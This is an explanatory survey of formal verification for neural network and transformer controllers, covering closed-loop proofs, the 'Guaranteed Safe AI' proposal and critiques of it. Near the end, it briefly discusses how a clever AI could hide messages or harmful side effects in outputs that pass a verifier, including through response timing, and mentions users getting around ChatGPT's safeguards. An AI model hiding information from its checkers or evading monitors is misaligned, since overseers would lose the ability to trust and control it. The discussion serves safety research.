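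Covering all reachable states with small robustness proofs is usually impractical. If an observation consists of five numbers between −1 and 1, covering all observations takes 100⁵, or ten billion, boxes of radius 0.01. Covering all histories of ten observations takes 10¹⁰⁰ boxes. A practical proof therefore has to cover a large region in one query.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to prove that a feed-forward controller is safe forever. The method starts from a control envelope, a rule that permits several actions in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the rule is safe forever. A network verifier then only has to show that the network obeys the rule at every state in the proof's invariant.

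Their running example is a car that approaches another car. In a simplified version, p is the gap, v is the speed at which it closes, and full braking reduces v by B = 5 metres per second every second. The car needs v²/(2B) metres to stop closing the gap, so the invariant is p > v²/(2B). Full braking preserves it, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. Coasting for one second preserves it only if

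p − v > v²/(2B)

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the stopping distance is 10 metres. The car may coast if the gap is 30 metres, since 20 metres will remain, but it must brake if the gap is 15 metres. The verifier checks a single decision, but checks it for every p and v in the invariant, and the resulting guarantee has no time limit.

Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, and v² is not linear. Teuber and colleagues developed a second method that splits a nonlinear query into linear ones without losing soundness or completeness. On a benchmark for airborne collision avoidance, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapped the unsafe regions in others. For a recurrent policy, the invariant would also have to include the hidden state.

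A property proved this way may not hold in reality if the environment model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

Small deviations in a policy's actions can also build up. Suppose each step adds a deviation of at most e to the state and multiplies the existing deviation by ρ. If ρ = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10e. If ρ = 1.1, it can reach 1,164e after 50 steps. A one-step error bound that is tight enough for a stable closed loop can therefore be too loose to be useful for an unstable one.

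### Transformer policies in a closed loop

Marzari and colleagues list transformer policies as an open problem because attention is not piecewise linear and draws on histories of varying length instead of a fixed hidden state. The only transformer entry in their table covers single-step robustness, and they rate it as not ready for use on trained policies.

If a transformer receives only the last k observations, the closed loop still has a state of fixed size, (s_t, o_(t−k+1), …, o_t). Each step drops the oldest observation and appends a new one. A window of ten observations with five numbers each adds 50 numbers to the environment's state. The same definitions of invariants and reachable sets apply. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to use this verifier's bounds to compute the reachable sets of a closed loop. For a transformer with a window,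 the bounds would have to cover attention when every entry in the window is uncertain.

A growing context has no fixed size. After t steps the state includes t observations, so the histories at each step lie in a space with more dimensions than before, and no single region can contain them all. A proof for unlimited time would need a separate set for each length or a summary of fixed size. Without the softmax, such a summary would exist. For a query q, keys k_i and values v_i, the output would be

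Σ (q·k_i) v_i = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q

and the matrix in brackets, which has a fixed size, would store everything needed from the past. The exponentials in the softmax prevent this separation. Real models do have a maximum context length, but treating it as a window of many thousands of tokens makes the state enormous.

Some published results do cover transformers in closed loops, though under restrictions that avoid much of this difficulty.

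In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) analysed an emergency braking system that has to stop before hitting a parked car. A second network replaces the camera, generating an image from the distance and four random numbers. In one version, the two networks together contain 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers. Cai and colleagues divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and computed which cells the car could move to.

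Rounding each computed set up to whole cells caused most of the error. A car 60 metres away that is barely moving covers at most 1.5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, but the cells are 60 centimetres wide. If the tool rounds after every step, the computed set can spread by a whole cell each time until it reaches the obstacle. Cai and colleagues therefore unrolled several steps before rounding. For the transformer version at ten decisions per second, they proved 390 cells safe when rounding after every step, 2,890 when rounding after every two steps and 5,707 after every three. Simulations found crashes from 3,517 other cells, and the remaining 7.8% were unresolved.

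This controller acts only on the current image, so its attention compares parts of that image rather than moments in time. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee safety in the real world.

Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, study a transformer that receives a window of recent states and imitates the optimal controllers of many linear systems. They prove that, under certain conditions, there is an invariant for the whole window: if every state in the window lies in a certain region, so does the next state.

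The conditions are demanding because the proof treats the transformer's error as a disturbance and bounds it by adding the transformer's largest possible output to the optimal controller's largest output. This bound does not depend on how well the transformer imitates the optimal controller. It would also apply to a controller that always gives the same average command, under which an inverted pendulum falls over. The conditions therefore cannot hold for systems that are unstable without control. Bin Mohaya and colleagues do not compute the region for any of their 28 systems.

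Their numerical certificates are statistical. For each system they simulated 1,000 runs of 500 steps and found, with 95% confidence, that the cost exceeds a threshold in at most 3.1% of runs. For 20 systems the threshold is less than 10% above the optimal cost, but for the inverted pendulum it is 1,100% above. A run with a low cost can still enter a forbidden state. For four small systems they also tested whether runs stay inside a fixed region, and bounded the failure rate at 1.1%.

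*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers decision transformers, which predict an action from the context and a target reward. It analyses them as statistical estimators fitted to recorded runs, rather than computing every state a trained policy can reach.

Language models can also act as policies. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe each state of a small environment in a prompt, run the model with a fixed random seed, and read an action from its answer. They do this only for states the policy can reach, then pass the resulting Markov chain to a model checker. No prompt includes earlier steps, so the context does not grow, and the network's size affects only the running time.

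In one test, language models had to cross a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole. Each move went in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of the five models fell in with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, met the safety requirement perfectly because it never fell in, but it could not complete the task. Its policy could reach only four cells, and any path to the goal passes through at least seven. These figures match a policy that always chooses "up" and slides along the top edge forever.

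### Requirements without a formula

There is no agreed formula for harm or deception to verify a model against. The frozen-lake requirement was at least exact, as are the requirements in most closed-loop proofs, which are inequalities such as "the cart stays within 1 unit of the centre".

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a formula expressing this requirement would need a very detailed model of the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

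Lying raises similar problems. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and uses this definition to prove that safety conflicts with its strict definitions of trust and general intelligence. But the definition counts an honest mistake as unsafe and allows true statements chosen to mislead. A theorem about false claims therefore does not settle whether a system deceives people.

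Developers can replace a vague concept such as harm with a measurable proxy, but a proxy that tracks harm in ordinary situations may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the proxy. They can also put a learned classifier for harm inside the formula, but any mistakes the classifier makes then carry over to the proof.

Sometimes it helps to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can write down exactly which images contain a pedestrian, but "the car never hits a pedestrian" can be specified in terms of positions. The hard part is then modelling the environment, including how pedestrians move and what the cameras record.

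### The "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and *Reluplex* co-author Clark Barrett, propose extending this kind of proof to advanced AI. They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

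A "guaranteed safe" system needs a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the outputs meet the specification according to the world model. The proposal for such systems ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Low on the scale | In the middle | At the top |
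|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained black-box simulator | causal models that experts have fully audited | no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification | natural language that an AI system interprets | logic with learned components for human concepts | everything that humans might want in any context |
| Verifier | ad hoc tests | a method that would cover every input if it ran forever | a sound bound on failure, with a proof that people can read |

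The guarantee can apply to the AI's output rather than its weights. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (early 2025), by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, defends a version in which the AI submits a plan, a program or a controller for a verifier to check, instead of acting on the world directly. This avoids having to bound attention in a very large transformer, but it requires output that a verifier can analyse.

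### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs of AI safety concern simplified models and not the world. Verified software helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the guarantee covered only the software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that proving safety against a world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time analysing threats directly.

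Ammann replies that a model can be imprecise and still sound. A model that only predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whenever the temperature is below 50, and that may be all a proof needs. Monitors can compare the model's predictions with reality and switch to a safer controller if the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but answers that a real guarantee would make it pointless. This is a fair criticism of calling the approach a guarantee, but it is less damaging to the design, since any proof that depends on a model is more useful if something checks the model during operation.

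Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI only has to find one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover every route. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

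Critics also doubt that anyone can specify safety in an open environment. Ammann answers that a verifier can often check something simpler, namely whether a trusted backup controller could still recover. In the car example, full braking is the backup. An untrusted controller may choose any action that leaves a gap longer than the stopping distance, so the verifier only has to look one decision ahead. This works if a safe fallback exists and the verifier can tell when it is still available, but neither condition is obviously met for a system that gives advice to people.

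Dickson doubts that the approach can address serious threats, because nobody can prove that a drone will never hurt anyone or that a chatbot will never misinform. Ammann concedes the point about chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, but recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and critical software. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but advanced AI in general when arguing that they are necessary.

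Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, gives a narrower answer about machines that synthesise DNA. The machine would only have to refuse any sequence missing from a list that a biosafety board has approved. A program can check whether a sequence is on the list, and the board would still judge which sequences are harmless.

A clever AI could also hide messages or harmful side effects in outputs that pass the check. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few practical tasks have a single correct solution, so Ammann also suggests limiting how much information the AI can convey by choosing between solutions. A commenter notes that the time the AI takes to answer could convey information too.

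Some critics appeal to computability theory, since no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, answers that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, even though no method can predict all programs. In Omohundro's design, the AI must supply a proof with each solution, and a gatekeeper rejects any solution without a valid one. Undecidability then means that the gatekeeper will reject some safe solutions, not that it will accept unsafe ones.

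The remaining dispute is about timing. Ammann expected AI to make formal methods require much less work, and noted that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems have since become far better at writing computer-checked proofs. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving, and thought the main difficulty was building the models and specifications.

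Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" in early 2025 and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, among others, was funding projects to test the proposal. The closed-loop proofs of Teuber and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues show that combining a model, specification and verifier can work for cars and aircraft with a few state variables. They do not test the disputed claim that this can work for advanced AI in complex environments. In July 2026, Marzari and colleagues still listed inaccurate environment models and rare failures over long horizons as open problems for policies far simpler than advanced AI.
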